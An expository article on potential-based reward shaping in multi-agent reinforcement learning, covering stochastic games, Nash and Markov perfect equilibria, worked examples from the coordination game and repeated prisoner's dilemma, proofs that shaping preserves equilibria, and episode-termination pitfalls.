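# Reward shaping in multi-agent reinforcement learning and its effect on equilibria

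## Stochastic games, learning agents and shaped rewards

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward over time. Reward shaping adds further rewards to those the task already provides, usually so that the agent learns faster or behaves in a way its designer prefers. With a single agent, the risk is that the added rewards change which behavior is best. When several agents learn together, each with its own rewards, there is often no single best behavior to preserve. Researchers instead look for an equilibrium, a combination of behaviors in which no agent can gain by changing only its own behavior. A game can have several equilibria, and some can be much better than others for all the agents.

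### The stochastic game

The usual model for several agents acting in a changing world is the stochastic game, also called a Markov game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, write it as a tuple (n, S, A_1, …, A_n, T, γ, R_1, …, R_n), where

- n is the number of agents;
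- S is the set of states the world can be in;
- A_i is the set of actions open to agent i;
- T(s, a, s') is the probability that the world moves from state s to state s' when the agents take the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n);
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward loses in weight for each step it is delayed;
- R_i(s, a, s') is the reward agent i receives for that move.

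At each step of a stochastic game, all the agents see the state and choose their actions simultaneously. The game then moves to its next state, and each agent receives its own reward. With one agent (n = 1), the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model for a single learner. If there is only one state, it is a repeated matrix game.

A policy π_i gives the probability that agent i takes each of its actions in each state. A joint policy π consists of one policy per agent, and π_−i denotes the policies of all agents except i. An agent's return is the discounted sum of its rewards, r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + …, and the value V_i(s, π) is agent i's expected return when play starts in state s and all agents follow π. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

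Now hold the other agents' policies fixed. Their choices become one more source of chance in the world, and agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process. A best response is an optimal policy in that process. A joint policy is a Nash equilibrium from the start state s_0 if every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, that is, if for every agent i and every alternative policy π'_i

V_i(s_0, π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(s_0, π'_i, π_−i).

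The gain from deviating measures how far a joint policy is from meeting this condition. It is the most an agent could add to its return by changing only its own policy, and it is zero for every agent at an equilibrium.

Authors differ on where the inequality has to hold. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, compare returns from the start state, while Lu and colleagues require the inequality at every state in S. A joint policy that meets the stricter requirement is a Markov perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium from the start state doesn't restrict what an agent would do in states that play never reaches, because its choices there don't affect its return, but those choices can keep another agent from deviating. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, each agent's policy must be a best response in the unreached states too.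 Every discounted stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has at least one such equilibrium, a result that Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, credits to Fink and to Takahashi, both in 1964.

### Agents that learn

An equilibrium is a property of the game, and nothing in its definition says how agents would get there. Most of the work on shaping in games uses independent learners: each agent runs a single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. The commonest such algorithm is Q-learning. The agent keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), one for each state and each of its own actions, and after every step it moves the relevant entry toward what it has just seen:

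Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)].

Here α is the learning rate, and the maximum is taken over the actions a' available in the next state. The agent follows an ε-greedy rule: with a small probability ε it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate.

Q-learning finds an optimal policy for a single agent in a fixed environment if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks suitably. This guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn at once, because each agent's policy keeps changing and the same action in the same state can lead to different results over time. Agents can instead learn the value of every joint action, but Devlin and Kudenko point out that this requires each agent to know what the others did, and that the number of estimates grows exponentially with the number of agents.

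### Why designers add rewards

Many tasks give rewards rarely. Lu and colleagues give the example of a soccer game in which a player gets credit or blame only once somebody scores. The player must then work out which of its many earlier actions mattered. Q-learning does this slowly. If all its value estimates start at zero, the first goal changes only the estimate for the last action before it. Later visits pass some of that value back to earlier actions, one step at a time. This takes a very long time in a large game, and when there are several learners, an agent that learns slowly is also slow to adapt when the others change. An extra reward for partial progress, such as getting the ball closer to the goal, gives the learner feedback much earlier.

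Shaping can also teach the wrong behavior. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point. This was a sensible response to the rewards, because the agent earned the bonus on the part of each lap that headed toward the goal, received no penalty on the rest, and could keep collecting the bonus if it never arrived.

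Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give a smaller version that can be worked out by hand. A bicycle moves along a row of four places. Each move has a reward of -1, reaching the goal at the far end adds 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns -1, so each round trip earns 1, and enough round trips earn more than the 100 for reaching the goal. To fix this, the designer can instead assign each place a number, rising by 3 with each step toward the goal, and add the change in that number to the reward for each move. A step back then earns -4 and a round trip earns -2, as it did with the original rewards, so going to the goal is again the best policy.

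This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form. The designer picks a potential Φ(s), any number at all for each state, and adds to the reward for a move from s to s' the amount

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. Wiewiora (2003) likens the potential to a landscape, with the added reward as the discounted change in height, and notes that no cycle through the states yields a net benefit from the shaping.

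The theorem of Ng and colleagues has two parts. The first is that, under standard conditions, the shaped and original Markov decision processes have the same optimal policies for any choice of Φ. The second is that this form of shaping is necessary if nothing more is assumed about the process, because any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive constant, may produce suboptimal policies. A bonus of another form may still preserve the optimal policies in some tasks, but it carries no guarantee for tasks the designer has not examined.

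The theorem also doesn't guarantee that shaping helps, which depends on Φ. Setting Φ(s) to the optimal value of each state would make learning nearly immediate, but a designer who knew those values wouldn't need to train an agent, so in practice Φ is an estimate of them. Klassen gives an example for a square grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. An agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 squares closer per step, so minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a fair estimate of the total reward for the rest of the trip. A bad estimate doesn't change the optimal policy but can make it slower to find.

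### A coordination game

Two small games show what changes when there is more than one agent. The first comes from *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999), with payoffs from Devlin and Kudenko. Two agents share every reward, and each has two actions, a and b. Play starts in state s1, where only agent 1's action matters. If it plays b, the game moves to s3 and then, whatever the agents do, to s6, where both receive 9. If it plays a, the game moves to s2, where matching actions lead to s4 and a reward of +10, while different actions lead to s5 and a reward of −10. Both branches are the same length, so discounting scales all three payoffs equally and doesn't affect how they compare.

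The game has at least two equilibria in which agent 1 enters the risky branch. In one, both agents then play a, and in the other, both play b. Each equilibrium yields 10, the highest payoff in the game, so neither agent can improve on it.

The safe outcome takes more care. Suppose agent 1 takes the 9, and let q be the probability with which agent 2 would play a at s2, a state that play now never reaches. Agent 2 cannot gain by changing its policy, since nothing it does affects the payoff. Agent 1 can compare 9 with what it would get by entering the risky branch:

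- playing a there: 10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10;
- playing b there: 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q.

The first exceeds 9 when q is above 0.95 and the second when q is below 0.05. The safe outcome is therefore an equilibrium from the start state only if agent 2 mixes at s2, playing neither action with probability above 95%. If agent 2 would always play a, agent 1 does better by entering and also playing a, which earns 10. Devlin and Kudenko list the safe outcome as the third equilibrium of this game without stating this condition. The condition is easy to overlook because agent 2's choice at s2 is never observed in play, and because a Q-learner's greedy policy normally puts all its probability on one action.

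Markov perfection also requires the agents to play best responses to each other at s2. They must therefore both play a, both play b, or both choose between a and b with equal probability. Choosing with equal probability has an expected value of 0, so agent 1 then prefers the safe payoff of 9. The safe outcome can therefore still occur in equilibrium, but only if q is exactly one half, rather than anywhere between 0.05 and 0.95.

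The safe outcome requires agent 2 to play its likelier action with probability at most (v − k)/(10 − k), where v is the reward for the safe branch and k is the reward for a mismatch. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat use a version with v = 7 in a survey of independent learners. At this v, the ceiling is 70% when a mismatch carries no penalty (k = 0) and about 97% when k = −100. The ceiling rises because agent 1 must be more confident in its partner to risk a worse mismatch.

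### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Agents in the coordination game want the same thing but might fail to get it, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma each agent has a reason to act against the other's interests. Each agent chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Mutual cooperation gives each agent R, and mutual defection gives each P. When only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. The payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S. These letters are standard for the payoffs and are unrelated to the transition function, the reward functions or the set of states. *Social Reward Shaping in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Babes, Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

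When the game is played once, its only equilibrium is for both agents to defect. An agent earns 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating if the other agent cooperates, and 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating if the other defects. Defecting earns more in either case, so both agents defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

Repetition changes this if the agents remember past play. Babes and colleagues let each agent see the last joint action, which makes the repeated dilemma a stochastic game with four states (CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own action written first). A deterministic policy picks C or D in each state, so there are sixteen such policies. The table shows five, each playing against a copy of itself with γ = 0.9 and CC as the start state.

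| Policy | At CC | At CD | At DC | At DD | Return from CC | Equilibrium from CC? | Markov perfect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | 10 | yes | yes |
| Grim | C | D | D | D | 30 | yes | yes |
| Pavlov | C | D | D | C | 30 | yes | yes |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | 30 | yes | no |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | 30 | no | no |

Always cooperate fails as an equilibrium strategy because its partner can defect forever and earn 40 instead of 30. Grim cooperates until somebody defects, then defects forever. An agent that defects against Grim gets 4 and then at best 1 per round, for a return of 4 + 9 = 13, compared with 30 for continuing to cooperate.

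Pavlov cooperates after a round in which both players did the same thing and defects otherwise. A player who defects once gets 4, then 1 in a round of mutual defection, and then cooperation resumes. The deviator's return is 4 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.2, slightly less than the 30 from continued cooperation. If the temptation rises from 4 to 5, the return becomes 30.2 and Pavlov is no longer an equilibrium. Babes and colleagues report that a mutually beneficial equilibrium of the kind they look for then needs two rounds of memory. Grim would still be an equilibrium at that temptation, but one slip ends its cooperation for good, and learners that explore slip all the time. Two Pavlov players cooperate again after a single round of punishment.

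Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, shows why the two kinds of equilibrium need separate names. When both agents play it from CC, neither gains by deviating. In state CD, where the agent has cooperated and its partner has defected, tit-for-tat makes the agent defect and the partner cooperate. The two then alternate from then on, which gives the agent a return of about 21. If the agent cooperated instead, play would go back to CC and its return would be 30. Deviating therefore gains the agent about 9 in a state that play from CC never reaches, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium from the start state but is not Markov perfect.

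Babes and colleagues tested each of the sixteen policies against a copy of itself and found that only always defect, grim and Pavlov are subgame perfect, which here means that each is a best response to itself from every state. The count excludes pairs of different policies and policies that randomize. Babes and colleagues also argue that two ε-greedy Q-learners can settle only on subgame perfect equilibria, since each learner nearly always takes the action it rates best in whatever state it is in. By that argument, two such learners would not settle on tit-for-tat, however well it does from the start state.

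### Two separate questions

Adding rewards for one or more agents to one of these games produces a shaped game with the same states, actions and transitions. Whether the shaped game also has the same equilibrium set, the collection of all Nash equilibria, depends only on the payoffs. For instance, a large enough added reward for cooperating makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the one-shot dilemma, which it was not before. Devlin and Kudenko and, separately, Lu and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping leaves the equilibrium set of a stochastic game unchanged.

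Even if the added reward leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, it may affect equilibrium selection, meaning which equilibrium the learners end up playing. Selection hardly matters with one agent, because all optimal policies of a Markov decision process earn the same return. The equilibria of a game can have different payoffs, such as 10 or 9 in the coordination game and 30 or 10 in the repeated dilemma. A guarantee that the set stays the same is therefore less reassuring in a game than the 1999 theorem is for a single agent.

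Which equilibrium agents reach depends on their experience during learning. Garrido-Merchán describes a game in which two agents share a payoff and each has three actions. Matching on the first action gives 10, on the second 6 and on the third 4. If one agent takes the first action and the other the second, both receive −20, and every other mismatch gives 0. All three matches are equilibria. Early in training, however, each agent's partner chooses more or less at random, so the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33. Both agents therefore drift toward the third action and end up with 4 instead of the 10 they could have had.

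The same problem arises in the coordination game. While agent 2 plays at random in s2, the risky branch is worth an average of 0 to agent 1, and the safe branch is worth 9. If agent 1 acts on these averages, it stops entering the risky branch except when it occasionally explores, so agent 2 has few chances to learn to match it. An added reward that draws agent 1 into s2 more often during those early rounds could change which outcome the agents reach, even if it left every equilibrium of the game unchanged.

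## Why potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged

Under potential-based shaping, an agent receives extra reward when play moves to a state of higher potential and a penalty when it moves to a state of lower potential. Over a whole run, the discounted sum of these rewards and penalties depends only on the starting state, so the agents' actions can't change it. The difference in return between any two of an agent's policies is therefore the same as before, and the game keeps exactly the same Nash equilibria.

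### The added rewards cancel

In a three-state example, play moves from s0 to s1 to s2 and ends there. Agent i's potentials are 4 at s0, 10 at s1 and 0 at s2, and γ = 0.9. The move from s0 to s1 adds 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 to the agent's reward, and the move from s1 to s2 adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second amount arrives one step later, so it is discounted to −9. The total is 5 − 9 = −4, the negative of the starting state's potential.

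Other routes from s0 to s2 give the same total. A direct move adds 0 − 4 = −4. An agent that goes to s1, returns to s0 and then moves directly to s2 collects 5, −6.4 and −4, which after discounting sum to 5 − 5.76 − 3.24 = −4. If the task itself gives a reward of 10 for the move from s1 to s2 and 7 for the direct move, the discounted return is 9 for the route through s1 and 7 for the direct route. Shaping lowers both returns by 4, to 5 and 3, so the route through s1 is still better by 2.

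For any trajectory s_0, s_1, s_2, …, the added rewards over the first T moves sum to

Σ γ^t [γΦ_i(s_{t+1}) − Φ_i(s_t)] = γ^T Φ_i(s_T) − Φ_i(s_0), with t running from 0 to T − 1.

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the potential of every state between the first and the last cancels, because the move into s_t contributes +γ^t Φ_i(s_t) and the move out of it contributes −γ^t Φ_i(s_t). If play continues forever, the final term γ^T Φ_i(s_T) shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. If play ends, that term is zero as long as the final state has potential zero (a non-zero potential there can break the result). The sum is then −Φ_i(s_0).

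Policies and transitions may be random, so one joint policy can produce many trajectories. Each of them shifts by the same amount, and so does their average. For every joint policy π,

V'_i(s_0, π) = V_i(s_0, π) − Φ_i(s_0),

where V'_i is agent i's value in the shaped game. Now put this into the condition for a Nash equilibrium, V_i(s_0, π_i, π_−i) ≥ V_i(s_0, π'_i, π_−i). Both sides fall by Φ_i(s_0), so the inequality holds in the shaped game exactly when it holds in the original. If chance picks the starting state, both sides fall by the average potential of the possible starting states, which no policy affects either.

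The repeated prisoner's dilemma illustrates this result. A designer who wants to encourage cooperation might give the state CC, in which both agents have just cooperated, a potential of 10 for each agent, and give the other three states 0. With γ = 0.9, shaping adds 9 to each agent's reward for a move into CC from another state and subtracts 10 for a move out of CC. Staying in CC changes the reward by 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 at every step.

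| Play from CC | Agent's original return | Agent's shaped return |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 10 | 0 |
| Both play Pavlov | 30 | 20 |
| Agent defects once against Pavlov, then follows Pavlov | 29.2 | 19.2 |
| Both always cooperate | 30 | 20 |
| Agent always defects against a partner that always cooperates | 40 | 30 |

Every return falls by 10. Defecting once against Pavlov still loses 0.8, and exploiting an unconditional cooperator still gains 10. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under any choice of potentials.

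### Two proofs of the theorem

Devlin and Kudenko prove the theorem by summing along trajectories, a technique from single-agent work by Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov. They hold the other agents at their equilibrium policies, vary agent i's policy, and show that shaping changes the return from each resulting sequence of play by the potential of the first state. Their proof assigns one fixed sequence to each joint policy, which is accurate only when nothing is random. The averaging step above extends the proof to random cases. This extension is necessary for games because agents sometimes have to randomize in equilibrium, as in Lu and colleagues' example of a soccer attacker who must be unpredictable to get past a defender.

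Lu and colleagues work state by state instead. For a given equilibrium, let Q_i(s, a) be agent i's expected return if the agents take joint action a in state s and follow their equilibrium policies afterward:

Q_i(s, a) = Σ_s' T(s, a, s') [R_i(s, a, s') + γV_i(s')].

In each state, these numbers are the payoffs of a small matrix game. A joint policy is an equilibrium at every state when the action probabilities it prescribes in each state are an equilibrium of that state's matrix game. Subtracting Φ_i(s) from all of agent i's payoffs in the matrix game at s leaves the comparisons between its actions as they were. It remains to show that the reduced payoffs are the ones the shaped game produces. Adding and subtracting γΦ_i(s') inside the sum gives

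Q_i(s, a) − Φ_i(s) = Σ_s' T(s, a, s') [R_i(s, a, s') + γΦ_i(s') − Φ_i(s) + γ(V_i(s') − Φ_i(s'))].

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, and the last is the next state's value minus its potential, discounted by γ. The reduced payoffs therefore satisfy the equation that defines action values in the shaped game. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution for a given joint policy, so V'_i(s) = V_i(s) − Φ_i(s) in every state.

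The two proofs are independent, since Lu and colleagues' article was under review when Devlin and Kudenko's appeared, but they arrive at the same identity. Devlin and Kudenko need it only from the start state, but the sum along a trajectory can begin at any state. Summing along trajectories also requires no assumption about how the agents choose their actions, so the proof covers agents that remember the whole history of play. Devlin and Kudenko expect the result to extend to games in which agents see only part of the state, if the potential is a function of what the agent observes. The same cancellation applies there, because each observation's potential is added once and subtracted once.

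In Lu and colleagues' theorem, each agent i has its own potential Φ_i. The agents' potentials need not be related, because the cancellation in the proof takes place within a single agent's return. With only one agent, the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. For agent i in a game, Lu and colleagues suggest using its equilibrium value, Φ_i(s) = V_i(s). At that equilibrium, an agent can then compare its actions by their immediate shaped rewards alone. However, a game with several equilibria can have several such value functions to choose from.

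### Why no other added reward has the same guarantee

Lu and colleagues also prove a converse. Any added reward that depends only on the states before and after a move, and does not come from a potential, changes the equilibrium of at least one stochastic game. They build this game from three states, adapting the single-agent proof of Ng, Harada and Russell.

In s1, player 1 has two actions. One leads directly to s3, and the other leads to s2, from which play moves to s3 at the next step. Play then stays in s3 forever. The other players also choose actions, but those actions have no effect on where play goes or on what player 1 earns. Write F(s, s') for player 1's added reward, and suppose for now that F(s3, s3) = 0. The route through s2 and the direct route then differ in added reward by

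Δ = F(s1, s2) + γF(s2, s3) − F(s1, s3).

If F comes from a potential, Δ is zero for any three states; otherwise, some three states have a nonzero Δ. Lu and colleagues take three such states and set the original reward for the direct move to Δ/2 and every other original reward to zero. When Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 in the original game. Shaping adds Δ more to the route through s2 than to the direct one, so the route through s2 is better by Δ/2 in the shaped game. When Δ is negative, the route through s2 is better in the original game and the direct route is better in the shaped game.

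The construction as printed works only if F(s3, s3) = 0. Otherwise an agent taking the direct route reaches s3 one step earlier and also collects the added reward there for one extra step. For γ below 1, the fix is to subtract F(s3, s3) from the added reward on every move before calculating Δ. This changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it leaves the equilibria unchanged.

Suppose a designer adds a bonus of 2 for moving from s1 to s2 and nothing elsewhere, so Δ = 2. Player 1 originally prefers the direct route, which earns 1, to the route through s2, which earns 0. With the bonus, the route through s2 earns 2, so player 1 prefers it instead.

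If the bonus stays the same and the reward for the direct move rises to 10, Player 1 prefers the direct route with or without the bonus, so the equilibrium doesn't change. In this game the bonus matters only when the direct reward is between 0 and 2, and Δ/2 is the middle of that range. The theorem therefore implies only that if a bonus isn't potential-based, its form alone doesn't guarantee that the equilibria stay the same. Such a bonus may still leave them unchanged in the designer's own game. The same qualification applies to the single-agent theorem of Ng and colleagues. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given single-agent task.

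The proof of the converse also has little to do with strategy. It uses a game in which only player 1's choice matters, which is effectively a single-agent task. This is enough to prove the theorem, because a guarantee for all games must also cover games of this kind. But the proof doesn't show how a bonus might change the equilibria of a game in which the players respond to one another.

### What else stays the same

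The identity V'_i(s, π) = V_i(s, π) − Φ_i(s) holds for every joint policy π, so shaping does not change the difference between an agent's values under two joint policies from the same starting state. Any property that depends only on such differences is therefore the same in the original and shaped games.

An agent's gain from deviating is the difference between two of its expected returns from s_0, so Φ_i(s_0) cancels. Shaping therefore also preserves every ε-equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain more than ε by deviating, with the same ε. Klassen makes the corresponding point for a single agent, where potential-based shaping preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones. This matters in practice because learning algorithms usually stop near an equilibrium, not exactly at one. The guarantee applies to the gap in units of reward, not as a percentage. If a policy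 is worth 9 and the best response is worth 10, the policy falls short by 1, or 10%. If shaping lowers both values by 5, the policy still falls short by 1, but that is now 20%.

Potential-based shaping preserves Markov perfect equilibria because the identity holds from every state. In the repeated dilemma, two tit-for-tat players form an equilibrium from CC, but each could gain about 9 by deviating in state CD. With a potential of 10 at CC, shaping adds 9 when the deviation brings the agent into CC, then subtracts 1 at every later step. Those later subtractions total 10 when valued from the next step, or 9 when discounted back to the deviation, so they cancel the initial bonus. The gain from deviating is still about 9, and tit-for-tat still isn't Markov perfect.

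The result also holds for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a joint policy at random from a distribution that all the agents know and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation. Each agent uses its recommendation to infer which policies the others are likely to have received, and averages its value over them. Shaping lowers this average by Φ_i(s_0) whichever policy the agent follows, so the gain from departing is unchanged. The same argument covers coarse correlated equilibria, in which each agent must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing the recommendation. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents reach these equilibria when they train against one another with no-regret algorithms, which keep an agent's average payoff from falling behind that of its best fixed action.

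Potential-based shaping also leaves the equilibria unchanged when one agent commits before the other. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, an agent earns 2 when both agents choose at once and 3.5 when it can first commit publicly to a random mixture of its two actions. Adding a constant to each agent's payoffs doesn't change the second agent's best responses, so the first agent still gains 1.5 by committing first.

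A designer can also shape only some of the agents, which is equivalent to giving the others a potential of zero everywhere. In the coordination game from the previous section, suppose that only agent 1 receives shaping, with γ = 1 and a potential of 5 at the start state s1, 10 at the risky state s2 and zero elsewhere. Shaping adds 5 to agent 1's reward when it enters the risky branch and subtracts 10 when it leaves s2, while taking the safe branch subtracts 5. If agent 2 would play a at s2 with probability q, the shaped value to agent 1 of entering and playing a is 20q − 15, and that of the safe branch is 4. Entering and playing a is therefore better when q is above 0.95, as before. By symmetry, entering and playing b is still better than the safe branch only when q is below 0.05. Agent 2's payoffs haven't changed, so the game has the same equilibria, including the safe one in which agent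 2 mixes.

### What does not stay the same

After potential-based shaping, rewards that summed to zero at every step usually no longer do. Suppose two opponents have the same potential function, and play moves from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 10. With γ = 0.9, each agent receives an extra 9, so their rewards for that move sum to 18. A designer can avoid this by making the second agent's potential the negative of the first agent's.

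The agents' interests remain opposed even without this precaution. Their values from the start state sum to −Φ_1(s_0) − Φ_2(s_0) under every joint policy, so whatever one agent gains from a change of policies, the other loses. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give a given player the same value, and this remains true after shaping, although the value is different. Similarly, teammates with different potentials no longer receive identical rewards at each step, but they still rank all joint policies from the start state in the same order.

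Shaping can change how agents' returns compare. If two agents each earn 30 in an equilibrium, and their potentials at the start state are 10 and 0, their shaped returns are 20 and 30. A designer judging whether an outcome is fair should use the original returns.

Shaping also changes ratios of returns, such as the price of anarchy, which is the best total return any joint policy achieves divided by the total return at the worst equilibrium. In the coordination game it is 20/18, or about 1.11. A potential of 5 at the start state for both agents changes it to 10/8, or 1.25, although the agents have the same choices and incentives as before. As with fairness, the meaningful figure is the one calculated from the original rewards.

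### Payoff changes in one-shot games

Game theorists have long known of payoff changes that preserve the equilibria of one-shot games. An early version of *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) illustrates two of them with payoffs in dollars. Multiplying player 1's payoffs by 5 doesn't change its best responses, and neither does adding 10 dollars to its payoff in every outcome where player 2 plays its third strategy. Player 1 can't control whether player 2 plays that strategy, so the extra money is the same whichever strategy player 1 chooses.

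Combining the two gives a positive affine transformation. It replaces agent i's payoff u_i(a) with

u'_i(a) = α_i u_i(a) + c_i(a_−i),

where α_i is any positive number and c_i may depend on the other agents' actions but not on agent i's own. Once the others have chosen their strategies, including random ones, the expected value of c_i is a constant. Multiplying by α_i keeps agent i's strategies in the same order. Every best response therefore survives, and so does every Nash equilibrium.

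In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose each agent receives an extra 2 whenever the other cooperates. Against a cooperator, defecting now yields 6 and cooperating yields 5. Against a defector, defecting still yields 1 and cooperating 0. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. But mutual cooperation now gives each agent 5 instead of 3, so mutual defection leaves each agent 4 worse off than mutual cooperation, compared with 2 before.

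Potential-based shaping doesn't alter stakes in this way. A stochastic game becomes one large one-shot game if each complete policy is treated as a single strategy. From a fixed start state, potential-based shaping is then a positive affine transformation of agent i's payoff, with α_i = 1 and c_i = −Φ_i(s_0), whatever policies the others follow. A designer can also multiply an agent's rewards by a positive constant, which multiplies the agent's gain from deviating by the same factor. Paying an agent at each step for the others' actions is generally not a positive affine transformation in repeated play, because the agent's behavior can influence what the others do next.

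The same transformations explain a second use of the word "potential", which Garrido-Merchán separates from the one in shaping. In a potential game, whenever one agent changes its action alone, its payoff changes by as much as a single function of the joint action, which is the same for all agents. Garrido-Merchán's example gives the row agent payoffs of 2 and 4 in the first row and 5 and 1 in the second. The column agent gets 2 and 4, then 4 and 0. The potential is 0 and 2, then 3 and −1. Subtracting the potential from the row agent's payoffs leaves 2 everywhere. Subtracting it from the column agent's leaves 2 throughout the first row and 1 throughout the second, so the remainder depends only on the row agent's action. The game is therefore a positive affine transformation of one in which both agents receive the potential as their payoff. *Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2004)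 shows that this holds in general, if the changes in payoff may be proportional to the changes in the function and not just equal to them. The potential in shaping is a function of states that the designer chooses, and any game can have one.

A converse like the one Lu and colleagues prove also holds for one-shot games. Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, consider transformations that calculate each new payoff from the same agent's old payoff in the same outcome, using a formula that may differ between outcomes. They prove that such a transformation preserves the Nash equilibria of every game only if it is positive affine. For bonuses added to payoffs, this means an agent's bonus may depend only on the other agents' actions.

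Their proof applies the transformation to a few well-chosen games:

- If all payoffs are equal, every joint strategy is an equilibrium. To keep it so, the formula for agent i's payoffs cannot depend on agent i's own action.
- If every agent except i has constant payoffs, the equilibria are exactly the joint strategies in which agent i plays a best response. A transformation that preserves all equilibria must therefore preserve best responses as well.
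- If another agent mixes equally between two of its actions, agent i weighs what a strategy gains against the first action against what it loses against the second. For this comparison always to come out the same way, equal differences in old payoffs must become equal differences in new ones. Only a straight-line formula does this, and its slope must be the same for all the others' actions.

This result, too, is about payoff changes that preserve the equilibria of every game. In a particular game, other changes can preserve them as well. Tewolde and Conitzer give an example from von Stengel, who compares a prisoner's dilemma with what he calls the Quality game. In the dilemma, the second player gets 3 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by cooperating. In the Quality game, the 3 becomes 1 and the other payoffs stay the same, so the second player's best response to a cooperator is to cooperate.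 The first player still does better by defecting whatever the second does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium of both games.

Another exception, from Liu, preserves all of a player's best responses. The player has three strategies, and its opponent has two. The first strategy yields 6 or 0, depending on the opponent's choice, the second yields 0 or 6, and the third always yields 4. If x is the probability of the opponent's first action, the second strategy is best when x is below 1/3, the third when x is between 1/3 and 2/3, and the first when x is above 2/3. Changing the second strategy's payoffs to 2 and 5 leaves these ranges unchanged. No positive affine transformation can produce this change in payoffs, because keeping the other two strategies' payoffs the same requires α = 1 and c = 0, which would keep the second strategy's payoffs the same too.

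A bonus might therefore preserve the equilibria of one particular game even though no theorem guarantees it, but this can be hard to confirm. Tewolde and Conitzer prove that deciding whether two three-player games have the same best responses is co-NP-hard, and they cite Du's proof that deciding whether two two-player games have the same Nash equilibria is also co-NP-hard. No algorithm can solve either problem efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. Checking whether one payoff table is a positive affine transformation of another is much easier, because it only requires solving a system of linear equations and inequalities.

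## Implementation details that break the guarantee

Potential-based shaping adds a state's potential to an agent's reward when the agent enters the state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so the equilibria of the game do not change. Training code can easily break this cancellation. An episode may end before the subtraction, or the amount subtracted may differ from the amount added. The remainder then acts like any other bonus, and agents may change their behavior to collect it.

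### How an episode ends

Most agents train in episodes: play runs for N moves to a final state s_N and then starts again. The potentials of the states in between cancel, so if U_i is agent i's return without shaping, its shaped return is

U'_i = U_i − Φ_i(s_0) + γ^N Φ_i(s_N).

The agents can't affect the potential of the starting state, but they can affect the discounted potential of the final state, because their actions influence where the episode ends and how many moves it takes.

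*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates the problem with a single agent that can end its episode at either of two goals. The first goal has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the state before them has a potential of 0. With shaping, the final move is worth 1,000γ at the first goal and 100 + 10γ at the second. The agent therefore prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and discount factors used in practice are nearly always much higher.

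Skipping the shaping reward on the final move, which Grześ had proposed in an earlier thesis, doesn't fix the problem, because the agent then keeps the potential of the state before the goal, γ^{N−1} Φ_i(s_{N−1}). Ng and colleagues' requirement that goal states themselves give no shaping reward isn't enough either, because the goal's potential enters the sum on the move that reaches it.

Setting the potential of the final state to zero fixes the problem. The last shaping reward is then −Φ_i(s_{N−1}), which cancels the potential the agent accumulated along the way. In the two-goal example, neither final move now adds anything, and the second goal is better by 100. Grześ also shows that any constant works if there is no discounting and all final states share it. With γ below 1, a shared constant C still contributes γ^N C, which favors short episodes if C is positive and long ones if it is negative.

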